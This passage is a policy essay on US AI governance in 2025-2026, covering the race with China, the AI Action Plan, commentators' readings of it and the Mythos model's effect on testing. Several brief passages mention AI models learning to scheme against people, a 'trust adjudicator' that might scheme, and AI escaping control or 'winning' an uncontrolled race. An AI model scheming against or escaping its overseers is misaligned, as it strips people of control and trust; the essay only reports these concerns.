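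Klein meant this as a warning against regulation, but it supports Buchanan's argument at least as much. In Klein's account, the heavy rules came after the accidents. A government that wants a fast-growing AI industry therefore has a selfish reason to prevent the first serious accident, since a frightened public may demand much harsher rules than Biden proposed. Buchanan said some chief executives had estimated that sharing their test results took one employee a day.

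Klein said the new administration would rather break things and fix them than move too slowly. But he agreed with Vance that people said too little about opportunity. He thought the government was unprepared for the opportunities too, since AI might propose many new drugs while clinical trials stayed as slow as ever. He was also frustrated with Buchanan's side, and asked, "Is this policy debate about anything?" People kept telling him that the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, but they became vague when he asked what to do about it.

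Buchanan thought it reasonable to see a change coming without having a detailed plan for 2027, but he considered the chip controls a good idea under almost any circumstances. Those controls, the forceful measure he defended with least hesitation, were aimed at China. His administration had been willing to use compulsion against a rival, but it had kept its safety testing almost entirely voluntary.

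### Does unsafe AI weaken the country that builds it?

Buchanan's railway story most clearly illustrates the argument that safety is a source of strength. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) extended the argument to exports, suggesting that US leadership on safety could make American products more attractive abroad. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thought that checking companies' claims would increase public confidence in AI and lead more people to use it.

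An advantage of this argument is that it would give the United States a reason to test its models even if China had no AI industry. It can also cover loss of control, which tends to be left out of "security", the term some officials had come to prefer.

This argument works less well for the worst dangers. Railway passengers who hear about crashes can stay at home, but most victims of a bioweapon would not be customers of the company whose chatbot helped make it. Buyers will pay for reliability. A hospital, for example, wants a chatbot that gives correct answers about medicines, but it gains almost nothing from the chatbot's refusal to help a stranger make a pathogen. In *America Lost the 5G Race*, Krejsa, Costello and Benich (2026) feared that Chinese systems could spread through poorer countries because they were "good enough, cheap enough", while Americans admired the quality of their own.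 If customers choose on price, few will pay extra for protection against a rare catastrophe, so governments would have to require it.

By 2026 even people who welcomed competition could find Trump's approach incomplete. In *The missing half of Trump's AI strategy*, Oren Etzioni (2026), a computer scientist who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, credited Trump with challenging American companies to develop and deploy better products. He called this "a healthy start" but thought better products were only half of a strategy. His op-ed, published in the conservative Washington Examiner, opened with the latest round of retaliation. The Pentagon had blacklisted dozens of Chinese companies, and in late June China put ten American firms on its export control list and barred government purchases from nearly fifty.

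### Making a deal with the rival

Miles Brundage had hoped that "security" would outlast "safety" as a political word. In April 2025, he and Grace Werner argued for cooperation, starting from the claim that China will have very powerful AI whatever Washington does. They thought export controls had slowed China but had also pushed its engineers to get more out of each chip. They also argued that ten times as much computing power yields much less than ten times the performance, so an American advantage in chips produces a smaller advantage in results. They therefore rejected the hope, which they attributed to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, that the United States alone might have very advanced AI.

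If both countries will have dangerous systems, each has a selfish reason to want the other to be careful. Brundage and Werner pointed to the Cold War, when the Americans and Soviets competed over nuclear weapons while signing arms control treaties and setting up hotlines. They wanted Washington to assure Beijing that it would not use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. Otherwise, they feared, China might cut corners on safety, attack the supply of chips or bring forward an invasion of Taiwan. They suggested checking each side's promises by tracking its use of computing power.

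They addressed all this to Trump, who had said he wanted to be remembered as a peacemaker. They noted that he had spoken of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away" and argued that a president with little interest in spreading liberal values might find it easier to make a narrow bargain with China. They also hoped Elon Musk would help, but he left the government about five weeks later.

Jason Hausenloy, an independent safety researcher who had commented on a draft of their article, appealed more boldly to Trump's vanity in *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025). RealClearWire published it six days before the White House released its Action Plan. Hausenloy separated two races, a distinction he took from the former official Mark Beall. He argued that the United States should compete hard over ordinary applications, such as drug discovery and even drone warfare, but should make sure nobody builds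 superintelligence. The winner of an uncontrolled race, he wrote, "might not be China or America, but the AI systems themselves".

Hausenloy used the language of national strength to ask for a stop. He proposed finding large data centres by their electricity use, putting location trackers on chips and, if necessary, threatening cyberattacks on data centres that broke the rules. Those threats could start the conflict that the deal is meant to prevent. His two races are also hard to separate in practice, because the same chips can train both kinds of system and inspectors would have to judge how capable a model would be before its training ended.

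Thomas Friedman's September 2025 column for the New York Times, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, made its case on trade grounds. He drew heavily on conversations with Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft. Friedman imagined that the best artificial hip was Chinese and contained AI that constantly collected data about its owner. He would not have it implanted unless the two countries had agreed on rules for such devices. Once AI is in everything, he argued, every product will raise the same worries as TikTok, and China and America will end up selling each other only soybeans and soy sauce.

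His remedy, "co-opetition", combines fierce competition with a common system of trust. Mundie wanted every AI product to contain a "trust adjudicator" that would check each proposed action against the laws of the country concerned or, where there was no law, against widely shared moral ideas. He and his colleagues had tried to teach a language model some basic moral reasoning by training it on 200 fables from two countries, and he thought this small experiment showed promise.

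The trade argument is good because it gives companies a financial reason to want rules. The proposed adjudicator is much less convincing. Friedman warned that AI models were learning to scheme against people, but Mundie insisted that only AI can regulate AI, so the adjudicator might scheme too. An adjudicator that applied Chinese law would also have to enforce Chinese censorship. Friedman conceded that the task might be impossible and asked for better ideas.

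Matt Sheehan (2026) made a more modest proposal in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Under "AI safety in parallel", each country would make its own systems safer for its own sake and share some information with the other about how it did so. He thought binding agreements were unlikely and trust was unnecessary. He argued that a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. He also warned against letting China offer safety measures in return for chips, because he thought a government that saw safety as a concession would do the work badly. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to persuade Trump with the prospect of a deal.

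Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* gave two examples of why Americans should care about AI safety in China. A cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing could disrupt the world as the Covid pandemic did. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models.

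After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments took the small step of agreeing to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to hold talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This was much closer to Sheehan's proposal than to Hausenloy's. Trump evidently saw no contradiction between racing China and talking to it. Earlier that month he had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

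### The race argument in numbers

The race argument is easier to judge with the two dangers written down separately. Let *p* be the chance that the rival gets the most powerful systems first, and *R* the harm if it does. Let *a* be the chance of a catastrophic accident, and *C* the harm that would follow. The total expected harm is then *pR* + *aC*. Going faster reduces *p* but increases *a*. Speed makes a country safer only if

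(fall in *p*) × *R* > (rise in *a*) × *C*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that going faster cuts the chance of a Chinese lead from 30% to 20% and raises the chance of an accident from 5% to 8%. Because the first risk falls by ten percentage points and the second rises by three, speed is worth it if an accident would be less than about 3.3 times as bad as a Chinese lead. Someone should therefore favor speed if they think a Chinese lead would mean permanent tyranny and an accident would mean a few days without electricity, but should favor slowing down if they think an accident could kill everyone and a Chinese lead would be bad but survivable.

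Thomas left out the accident, which amounts to setting the rise in *a* at zero, so that any reduction in *p* justifies more speed. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, did mention both dangers. In an order on military AI he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Race Isn't Real*. By imperfect alignment he meant AI whose aims don't quite match those of the people using it. He was stating the inequality above in words, though he didn't estimate either side in the quoted sentence.

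Hausenloy reports a stranger answer from Cruz, who said he would rather become American paperclips than Chinese ones. The joke refers to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. But it would make no difference to the victims of such an accident which country's AI caused it.

A better defence of speed is that China could have an accident too. If Chinese developers were much more careless than American ones, an American lead would reduce both dangers, provided the Americans stayed more careful while they hurried.

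The figures also depend on China's pace staying the same whatever the United States does. If China is not trying to build superintelligence, *p* is low from the start and the United States gains very little by going faster. If China speeds up in response, *p* may return to 30%. The United States would then have accepted three more points of accident risk without any benefit, and China would be taking more risk as well. Brundage and Werner worried about this, as did Sheehan, who thought that leaders with no information about the other side's safeguards would assume it had none.

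### Is China really racing?

DeepSeek's cheap model, released on the day Trump took office, convinced many Americans that China was close behind. But China's progress does not show what its government is trying to build. Hausenloy pointed out that a report from a Communist Party meeting had listed AI alongside biohazards and natural disasters, and Friedman wrote that Mundie often found Chinese experts far more worried about the dangers than people in American industry or government. Such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind has good reason to recommend caution to the country ahead. They are still some evidence against the view that China will take any risk to win.

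*The AI Race Isn't Real*, listed on the website of the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, disputes that the race exists. The article describes the race as "at the center of the administration's deregulatory turn" and quotes Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. If there is no race, the administration loses its main reason for dropping the safety rules.

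People disagree about where the race ends. For Thomas, it ended with superintelligence. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said he would define winning as the whole world consolidating around American technology, according to a June 2025 column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. In that contest for customers, a country can lead one year and trail the next. A country that came second would lose money and influence, but nobody would rule the world, so *R* is much smaller than Thomas supposed. Officials who used Thomas's stakes to justify policies aimed at Sacks's goal were overstating the case for speed.

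A country can lose the AI race for many reasons unrelated to safety rules. Axios agreed with the race theory about how high the stakes were, but thought Trump was running the race badly. It argued that winning would require allies to buy American systems and help keep advanced chips from China, while Trump was insulting Canada and Europe and threatening them with tariffs.

China's record also casts doubt on whether dropping safety rules makes a country much faster. Sheehan pointed out that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years under the world's most burdensome AI regulations. Under rules from 2023, companies had to register their models and ask them thousands of sensitive questions before release, and a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90%. Some companies waited months for approval and others gave up on generative AI. China's experience shows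 that a country can impose far heavier rules than Biden's and remain competitive, though Sheehan did not claim that regulation had helped it catch up. The tests were mostly about censorship, so they are little evidence that Chinese models are safe.

### What the argument gives away

A writer who accepts the race so that people will listen to the case for safety may find it hard to ask for measures that take time. For example, Trump called off the May 2026 order on voluntary tests a few hours before the signing ceremony, telling reporters that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", as Sheehan recounts. Two weeks later he signed a weaker version, with 30 days for testing before a model's release instead of 90.

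The AI Now Institute, the research group where Heidy Khlaaf works, raised a broader objection in 2025, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It reasoned that if people believe a machine that can solve everything is about to arrive, its supporters can dismiss harm to the climate, workers or public services as necessary to get there first. The institute also blamed people who warn of existential risk, arguing that their descriptions of AI as immensely powerful had encouraged investors to fund it and governments to keep it from China. It recalled that in the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on an ambitious AI programme, partly out of fear of Japan, and got little from it.

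Thomas's column is good evidence for the point about existential risk, since he took his account of what was at stake from the people who wanted AI regulated. The AI Now Institute was less convincing when it suggested that the power of these systems was largely a myth. Within about a year, Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at hacking that it helped push Trump towards his order on testing. But even people who expect AI to become enormously powerful can agree that the prospect of AGI should not settle every other question in advance.

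People who argued for safety in national terms could reply that nobody in Washington was listening to any other argument. Klein had found that beating China was the one aim nobody disputed, and Axios called the fear of a Chinese victory a rare belief that Trump and Biden shared. The order Trump finally signed was about hacking. An adviser might have got a second meeting by opening with Chinese hackers, but probably not by opening with extinction.

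That reply is mostly right about how to get a meeting. It is less clear that the language did much to produce the order, because Mythos had let officials see a danger for themselves. The measures that survived when argued in these terms were also the ones that delayed the companies least. Asking for a slowdown remained difficult, though by September 2026 some were trying to present even that as a way to win. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) adapted a military saying to argue that slow AI is smooth and smooth AI is fast.

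## Whether the AI Action Plan dropped safety or kept it under other names

Until July 2025, writers had to judge Trump's AI policy from a revoked order, a short speech and a one-sentence goal. The AI Action Plan contained around a hundred proposals, most specific enough to check a column's claims against. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, three officials wrote it: Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office; David Sacks, the AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser.

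The proposals in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) are more mixed than the statement on an opening page, where Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Read alone, that statement suggests that the dominance framing had replaced the safety framing altogether.

### What the plan would remove

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is a plain-text copy of the plan's three chapters, the first of which opens with proposals to cut regulation. The White House budget office would work with every agency to "identify, revise, or repeal" rules, guidance and agreements between agencies that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". Officials would review the investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began under Biden, and try to change or cancel past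 orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Agencies would consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI funding.

An official could use the plan's words "unnecessarily" and "unduly" to cancel a great deal or almost nothing. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, an item-by-item review, Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether similar wording about state laws effectively meant any restriction at all.

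Most columnists noticed the proposed deletion from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps organizations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Trump's advisers wanted NIST, the government's standards agency, to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Many people had counted misinformation and diversity as AI safety concerns, but neither involves weapons or loss of control, and the rest of the guide would stay. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which wanted the federal government to stop writing central frameworks, complained that the revised guide would still be a tool for setting the industry's priorities. The advisers also wanted the government to buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

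The plan did not cancel a federal duty to test frontier models, because there never was one. Biden's order had required companies to report test results, and the advisers did not propose restoring that duty. They wrote that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and "foreshadowed" is fair because the order did not itself require testing.

### What it would keep or add

The word "safety" appears once in the AI Action Plan's three chapters, as part of "safety-critical". The chapters still include much of the work that people used to call safety.

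One section of the AI Action Plan calls for breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness. Control means keeping a system from doing harm even if it is working against the people who run it. Robustness means a model keeps working properly when someone feeds it misleading inputs. The advisers conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. They wanted DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run a programme on all three problems with CAISI, the testing centre whose name had just lost the word "safety". They also proposed a hackathon in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses.

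The AI Action Plan says that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and "other applications where lives are at stake". This gives an old safety concern a new justification. A researcher who fears that AI will escape human control and a general who wants reliable equipment could support the same grant.

The AI Action Plan says the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI would test frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and check adversaries' systems for backdoors. The plan argues that American models, being the most advanced, offer a preview of what adversaries will soon have. NIST would also write guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI, and over time regulators should explore using evaluations when they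 apply existing law. But developers would not have to take part, and the plan does not say what officials should do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

On paper, the AI Action Plan's biosecurity section is stricter than Biden's rule on synthetic DNA, which covered life-science grantees. The plan would require every institution that receives federal money for scientific research to use suppliers who screen orders and verify their customers. It calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Suppliers would also share data to help them spot malicious customers.

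Several other items deal with attacks and accidents. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure share information about threats to AI systems. Incident response teams would prepare for AI failures. Officials would help companies protect their technology from hackers and insiders, and would write standards for military data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. Miles Brundage had asked for much the same after Vance's speech.

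The section on open models is hard to reconcile with all this. It says the government should encourage models that anyone can download and modify, because start-ups and academics need them and because American ones could become a world standard. It doesn't mention that a user who can modify a model can also remove its safeguards. Mowshowitz pointed out that, for the same reason, nobody can ensure that an open model stays "founded on American values", as the advisers hoped. The three chapters also don't mention AGI, superintelligence or the possibility of a system escaping its developers.

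### Orders and recommendations

The plan's proposals are formally recommendations, not orders. They all appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and the introduction, which Chiang reproduces on his website, gives the plan's objective as "to articulate policy recommendations" that the administration can deliver. But nearly every proposal begins with a command such as "establish" or "evaluate", and most name a lead agency, so they read like instructions. An agency head who works for the president may treat a recommendation from the president's closest advisers as an order, particularly if it names the agency.

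The AI Action Plan is firmer on some safety measures than on others. It proposes to "require" DNA screening, but only to "explore" ways of checking where advanced chips are and to "consider" a formal guideline on detecting deepfakes. Even the screening requirement would not bind any university until an agency wrote it into the terms of its grants.

The same day, Trump gave three parts of the plan legal force through executive orders on data centre permits, exports and what he called "woke AI". Only the last dealt with a risk from the models themselves, that of ideological bias. Mowshowitz noted that this order let companies comply with its neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions, and he didn't expect it to change what the government bought. None of the orders covered interpretability, weapons testing or biosecurity.

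### What the columns covered

In February, Parmy Olson had wanted compulsory testing. In *The White House's AI Plan Is a Gift to Big Tech* (2025), she now saw "a great loosening of rules". James Pethokoukis, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), approved of most of the plan in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* (2025) but worried about what was missing. Michael Rosen, a lawyer who also writes for AEI, took a similar view in the Washington Examiner's *Two cheers for Trump's AI action plan* (2025).

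In Blaze Media's *Trump's new AI Action Plan reveals our digital manifest destiny*, the engineer and essayist Stephen Pimentel was more interested in the plan's language, which reminded him of the Apollo programme, the transcontinental railway and the old belief in a frontier to conquer. Frances Mack criticized the plan in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025). Two specialist newsletters, Mowshowitz's and Transformer, were pleasantly surprised. Transformer published *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* two days after the launch.

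| Writer | Parts of the plan discussed | Risk sections left out |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | Chip exports, open models, consumer protection, "safety controls" in general | Interpretability and control, model testing, biosecurity, cyber defence |
| Pethokoukis | Research, permits, energy, exports; model evaluation in one clause | Interpretability and control, biosecurity, cyber defence |
| Rosen, Washington Examiner | Red tape, jobs, ideological bias, copyright; biosecurity and cyber defence in passing | Interpretability and control, model testing |
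| Pimentel, Blaze Media | Red tape, ideological bias, power and data centres, exports | All of them |
| Mack, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Bias, climate, jobs, data centres, exports; incident response in one line | Interpretability and control, model testing, biosecurity |
| Transformer | Interpretability and control, model testing, biosecurity, chip controls, state laws | Cyber defence |
| Mowshowitz | Nearly everything | None |

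Someone who read only the first five would hardly know that the plan dealt with dangerous models, whether those writers liked the plan or not. Other commentary followed the same pattern. Reason thought removing regulatory barriers mattered most, and R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* praised the plan for trusting in the freedom to innovate. Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025), in *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation*, also saw mainly deregulation, but deplored it. Fortune (2025) called the launch event a victory lap for "accelerationists", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

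A short column can't cover a hundred proposals, and the plan's opening pages give readers little reason to look for biosecurity near the end. The omission is strangest in the Bulletin, which was founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb. Mack's column there didn't mention the government's proposal to test whether AI could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund the Bulletin, told Transformer that parts of the plan were a "step in the right direction". A Lawfare writer who went to AI happy hours on Capitol Hill in the days after the plan's release found that people worried about AI's risks were pleasantly surprised.

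### Mistakes the text can correct

The clearest error came from AEI, though not from Pethokoukis or Rosen. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a blog post on what to watch, lists interpretability first among the "high-stakes gaps" it says the plan overlooks, and calls it unsettling that even designers don't fully understand their models. But the plan has a section on interpretability, which starts with nearly the same remark. That section has no budget, which might have been a fair criticism.

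Olson made the opposite mistake. In the full column, which TechCentral reprinted, she claimed that the plan "pledges rigorous AI safety controls" and found this hard to reconcile with Trump's decision in January to cut oversight of the most powerful models. The plan makes no such pledge. It proposes research on control and voluntary testing, which a government can consistently offer after abolishing a compulsory rule. Her misreading made the president's advisers look hypocritical when they were only doing less than she wanted. Her count of only two uses of the word "China" is correct for the plan's three chapters, although "Chinese" appears three more times.

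Mack wrote that the administration was "equating DEI and climate change to misinformation", but misinformation is one of the three subjects that NIST would delete from the framework, so the advisers were not using it as a label for the other two. Her headline about gutting regulation also fits poorly with her observation that the United States had little red tape to remove compared with Europe and even with some Chinese rules.

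Pethokoukis was right that the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. He worried that this left the country exposed to machines that "take actions contrary to" their makers' wishes. The plan's research on control bears directly on that danger, but he granted only that the plan "nods at model evaluation and national security".

The plan contradicts the claim that Trump had dropped safety altogether. But writers who complained that companies no longer had to tell the government anything, or that nobody would name the worst danger, described the text accurately.

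### Would the administration carry it out?

Olson's best argument was about the gap between the advisers' plan and Trump's conduct. The advisers called for "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced chips, yet that same month Trump had let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China, reversing an April ban. According to the TechCentral reprint, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied against the ban, which the company expected to cost it $15 billion in revenue. Huang and Sacks argued that if Nvidia didn't sell to China, a Chinese company such as Huawei would, and would spend the money on research. Olson called this a highly optimistic bet. She thought Silicon Valley was now steering the White House, and that the China hawks and the "doomers" who wanted stronger safety controls were losing influence.

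Mowshowitz also found the section on export controls surprising after the H20 decision. The section's specific proposals aim to catch smugglers and control parts for chipmaking machines, and they leave open which chips Nvidia may sell. But Olson's example shows that Trump would set aside the spirit of the plan at a large company's request, even on China, where the plan is most hawkish. That is a bad sign for the weaker sections on safety. However, no company stood to lose $15 billion from interpretability research, so those sections had fewer opponents.

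Most people who liked the safety proposals had doubts about whether they would work in practice. Transformer pointed out that an "evaluations ecosystem" is of little use if companies don't have to evaluate their models, and that nobody knew how much money interpretability would get. Mowshowitz's most common complaint was that the provisions lacked enforcement. He wanted to know how officials would make sure they could test models before release, and what they would do if they found a problem. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, gave the plan a grade of "would be real nice if it happens".

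The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations in the plan. As of 27 August 2026, the administration had completed a public administrative step for seven and partly implemented 54. Work continued on nine, and the audit could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. These figures slightly overstate the administration's progress, because most of the evidence consists of guidance, task forces and requests for information. Agencies made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document.

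Model testing was among the areas that had progressed most. Besides CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Wilson Center lists one of GLM-5.2 and a preliminary assessment, made with the British institute, of how well Kimi K3 can hack. All three models are Chinese. The advisers had also wanted tests of American models, partly to warn of what adversaries would soon have, but most of those results are not public. The public record also doesn't show how agencies use the findings, so Mowshowitz's second question still has no general answer. In June 2026 the administration did temporarily use export controls to restrict foreigners' access to an Anthropic model, after the company's own partners had reported ways around the safeguards. The plan had recommended export controls for chips.

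The biosecurity section had the firmest wording but the fewest results. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide screening rule with the enforcement that the advisers had asked for, and no system for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Federal grantees still worked under a 2024 framework that relies on suppliers to attest that they screen. Some of the work may be secret, but a screening rule would have to be public because universities must follow it.

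The administration moved faster on deregulation than on safety. In September 2025 the White House science office asked the public which rules were holding AI back. By January 2026 Trump had signed an order against state AI laws, and the Justice Department had a task force to challenge them in court. Those who doubted that the plan had kept safety were therefore partly right. The administration did act on safety, but mainly in ways that imposed no obligations.

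### What the writers meant by safety

Knowing what the plan said would not have settled all of the columnists' disagreement. Rosen and Mack both cited Google's Gemini drawing black Nazis and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler". Rosen thought these failures showed why the government should insist on unbiased models. Mack quoted Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School, who thought they showed that language models are unreliable and lack social context. Mack feared that the attack on "woke" AI was disguised censorship.

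Both were worried about what a chatbot tells people. Blaze Media, which published Pimentel's column, also ran *MAGA meets the machine* (2025), which expresses the same worry. It presents AI as a weapon that conservatives feared "woke elites" would use, and credits Trump with acting to block the threat. Evidence about pathogen screening would not change the minds of people arguing about what chatbots say. Mowshowitz, who worries about human extinction, was content to see misinformation and diversity deleted from the risk framework, while Mack saw the deletion as a serious loss. She could therefore think the plan had dropped safety, and he could think it had kept some, without either misreading it.

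Mack also counted harms unrelated to how a model behaves. The advisers wanted to streamline or reduce rules under the Clean Air Act to speed up data centres. She cited allegations that xAI had run 35 gas turbines in Memphis for more than a year without air quality permits, and noted that Google's emissions rose 48% between 2019 and 2024. The plan weakens AI safety if the term includes air quality near data centres.

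Pethokoukis and Rosen both wanted less regulation but still thought the plan should deal with catastrophe. Pethokoukis wanted the government to respond to real harms as they emerge rather than regulate in advance. But on superintelligence he cited a paper whose proposals include oversight of data centres and rigorous alignment testing, both of which would have to come before the harm. Rosen called the chance of a civilization-ending disaster "very slim" but not trivial, and wanted companies to build in some form of "kill switch". Yet in the same article he was glad that California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down.

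Neither writer reconciled these positions. But both raised the possibility of runaway AI in conservative publications while praising Trump, five months after Mowshowitz and others had feared that Washington was making the subject taboo.

Mowshowitz thought the advisers meant the plan to prepare for AGI "without explaining that it is doing this", and at first he didn't mind. He thought this silence helped the plan please both readers who were worried about AI and those who weren't, because the worried cared about what the government would do, while many of the unworried cared about its tone. He also argued that nobody can deploy a system they can't rely on, so the two camps wanted many of the same things for now. He was willing to let officials talk as optimistically as they liked if they took the right precautions.

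About a week later he was less comfortable with this trade. In *The Week in AI Governance*, he still thought the proposals were as good as anyone could reasonably have hoped for, but he called the rhetoric terrible. He feared that officials would take praise for the proposals as praise for the whole approach, and that talk of a race the United States must win would push China to race harder. He wrote that nothing in the proposals themselves made future cooperation harder. That is generous, because the advisers wanted American diplomats to press for international rules that "promote innovation", and he had complained in his first review that they listed nothing about safety there. Biosecurity is the only area of AI risk where they called it essential that other countries adopt the same safeguards. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) states the objection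 in its title.

Mowshowitz's example of the harm the rhetoric could do was a Wall Street Journal editorial. By his account, the editorial board supported the plan because it would help beat China. The board criticized Trump for holding back renewable energy and skilled immigration, which a country trying to win would want, and thought the fuss about "woke AI" was a distraction. He said it ruled out any cooperation and did not mention that AI might carry other risks. The editorial shows how easily someone could support the whole plan without noticing the parts on safety. It is weaker evidence that the rhetoric was to blame, because the same board had been arguing since January that more regulation would make it harder to compete with China.

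## Whether the safety argument had ended: the test of 2026

Peter Wildeford, the AI analyst who had agreed with much of Vance's speech, wrote that week that he expected the consensus on AI safety to be "quite different" in 2026. He said many people had concluded from the Paris summit that worries about AI safety were obsolete and might never return, and he thought they were giving too much weight to the latest news.

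He had two reasons. The consensus had changed every year since 2022. He also recalled COVID, which people first dismissed and then expected to transform society permanently. Both views turned out to be wrong, and he expected opinion about AI to settle between extremes too.

The forecast came true, but it could hardly have failed. Wildeford did not say which way opinion would move or what would move it, so the forecast would also have come true if everyone had forgotten about AI risk that year. His COVID comparison was more specific and less accurate. It suggested that opinion would settle between the extremes, but it had hardly settled there by September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies wanted development to slow down and Trump was calling himself the "Hoax Buster".

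Wildeford also guessed that France would regret ignoring the International AI Safety Report at its own summit. Macron's decision to host the signing of a call for AI safety in November 2026 suggests at least a change of mind.

The other side's bluntest verdict was the title of *The world is giving up on AI safety* (Lee, 2025), published in the newsletter Understanding AI the day after Vance spoke. It described that week reasonably well, since most of the leaders in Paris wanted to talk about growth, but it was a poor prediction of the following year. Zvi Mowshowitz had hedged a little more, writing that the hope of governments acting together "seems to be dead". MacCarthy had seen a chance to marginalize talk of extinction for good, and that hope fared worst, because nineteen months later the president of the United States was talking about extinction in public.

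### Mythos

Opinion among the powerful had not yet shifted in early 2026. Nonzero's *Winning the AI race could be bad* described an AI summit in India at which Prime Minister Modi encouraged a dozen industry leaders to hold hands on stage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who are known to loathe each other, would not do it. But the newsletter found that they still agreed that American AI had to move at "warp speed".

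Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved very good at finding ways to break into computer systems, changed minds in Washington. Anthropic offered it only as a preview to roughly 50 companies and planned to expand access to about 120. The White House opposed the expansion on security grounds. It also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve both those companies and government customers, which Anthropic denied. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

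Officials had heard warnings about AI for years, and many had decided that the people warning them were exaggerating or wanted something. Mythos was harder to dismiss because the government's own hackers could try it. Officials didn't have to trust Anthropic's account of it or have a view on whether AI might one day escape control.

By early May the New York Times had reported that the administration might issue an executive order setting up a working group of technology executives and officials to consider how to oversee AI. One option was a formal government review of new models. People in the industry and the administration thought the review could resemble one Britain was developing, in which several government bodies check that models meet safety standards.

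On 5 May CAISI, the government's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give the centre versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what a model is able to do, including what the safeguards would normally block. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings.

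Bartholomeusz (2026), an Australian columnist, wrote the next day of an "abrupt U-turn". That is about right for the White House's attitude, but it exaggerates the change in what the testers did. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of which must date from well before Mythos, and the new agreements built on earlier partnerships that officials had renegotiated to fit the AI Action Plan. Trump's government had been testing models all along, while some of its most senior members mocked the reasons for doing so.

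### Casey Newton returns to the Paris speech

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, criticized Vance's speech when Vance gave it. He returned to the speech the week of the CAISI agreements, in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He recalled warning of the "dangerous negligence" of a policy that amounted to little more than waiting to see what happened.

Newton begins with Vance's line about hand-wringing, then shows that other officials shared his view. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, had accused a "doomer industrial complex" of spreading fear to capture regulators. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up an atmosphere of fear. The administration had also acted on these views. Newton cites an Axios report that officials were pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and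 Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety and transparency bills.

After Mythos arrived, officials revived a Biden-era idea that they had mocked. Newton described the mood as "a mild panic" and enjoyed the contradictions. The Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its technology for every lawful purpose. As a result, one group of officials was phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while another was trying to get more agencies access to Mythos.

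Newton thought politics was pushing the same way. The public disliked data centres, and the government's case for AI, which he summed up as getting rich and beating China, had persuaded few people outside venture capital firms. He expected Trump's attempt to block state AI laws to become even less likely to pass, and pressure to keep advanced chips from China to grow. He also hoped, without much confidence, that the United States would work with Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies on a common approach to powerful models.

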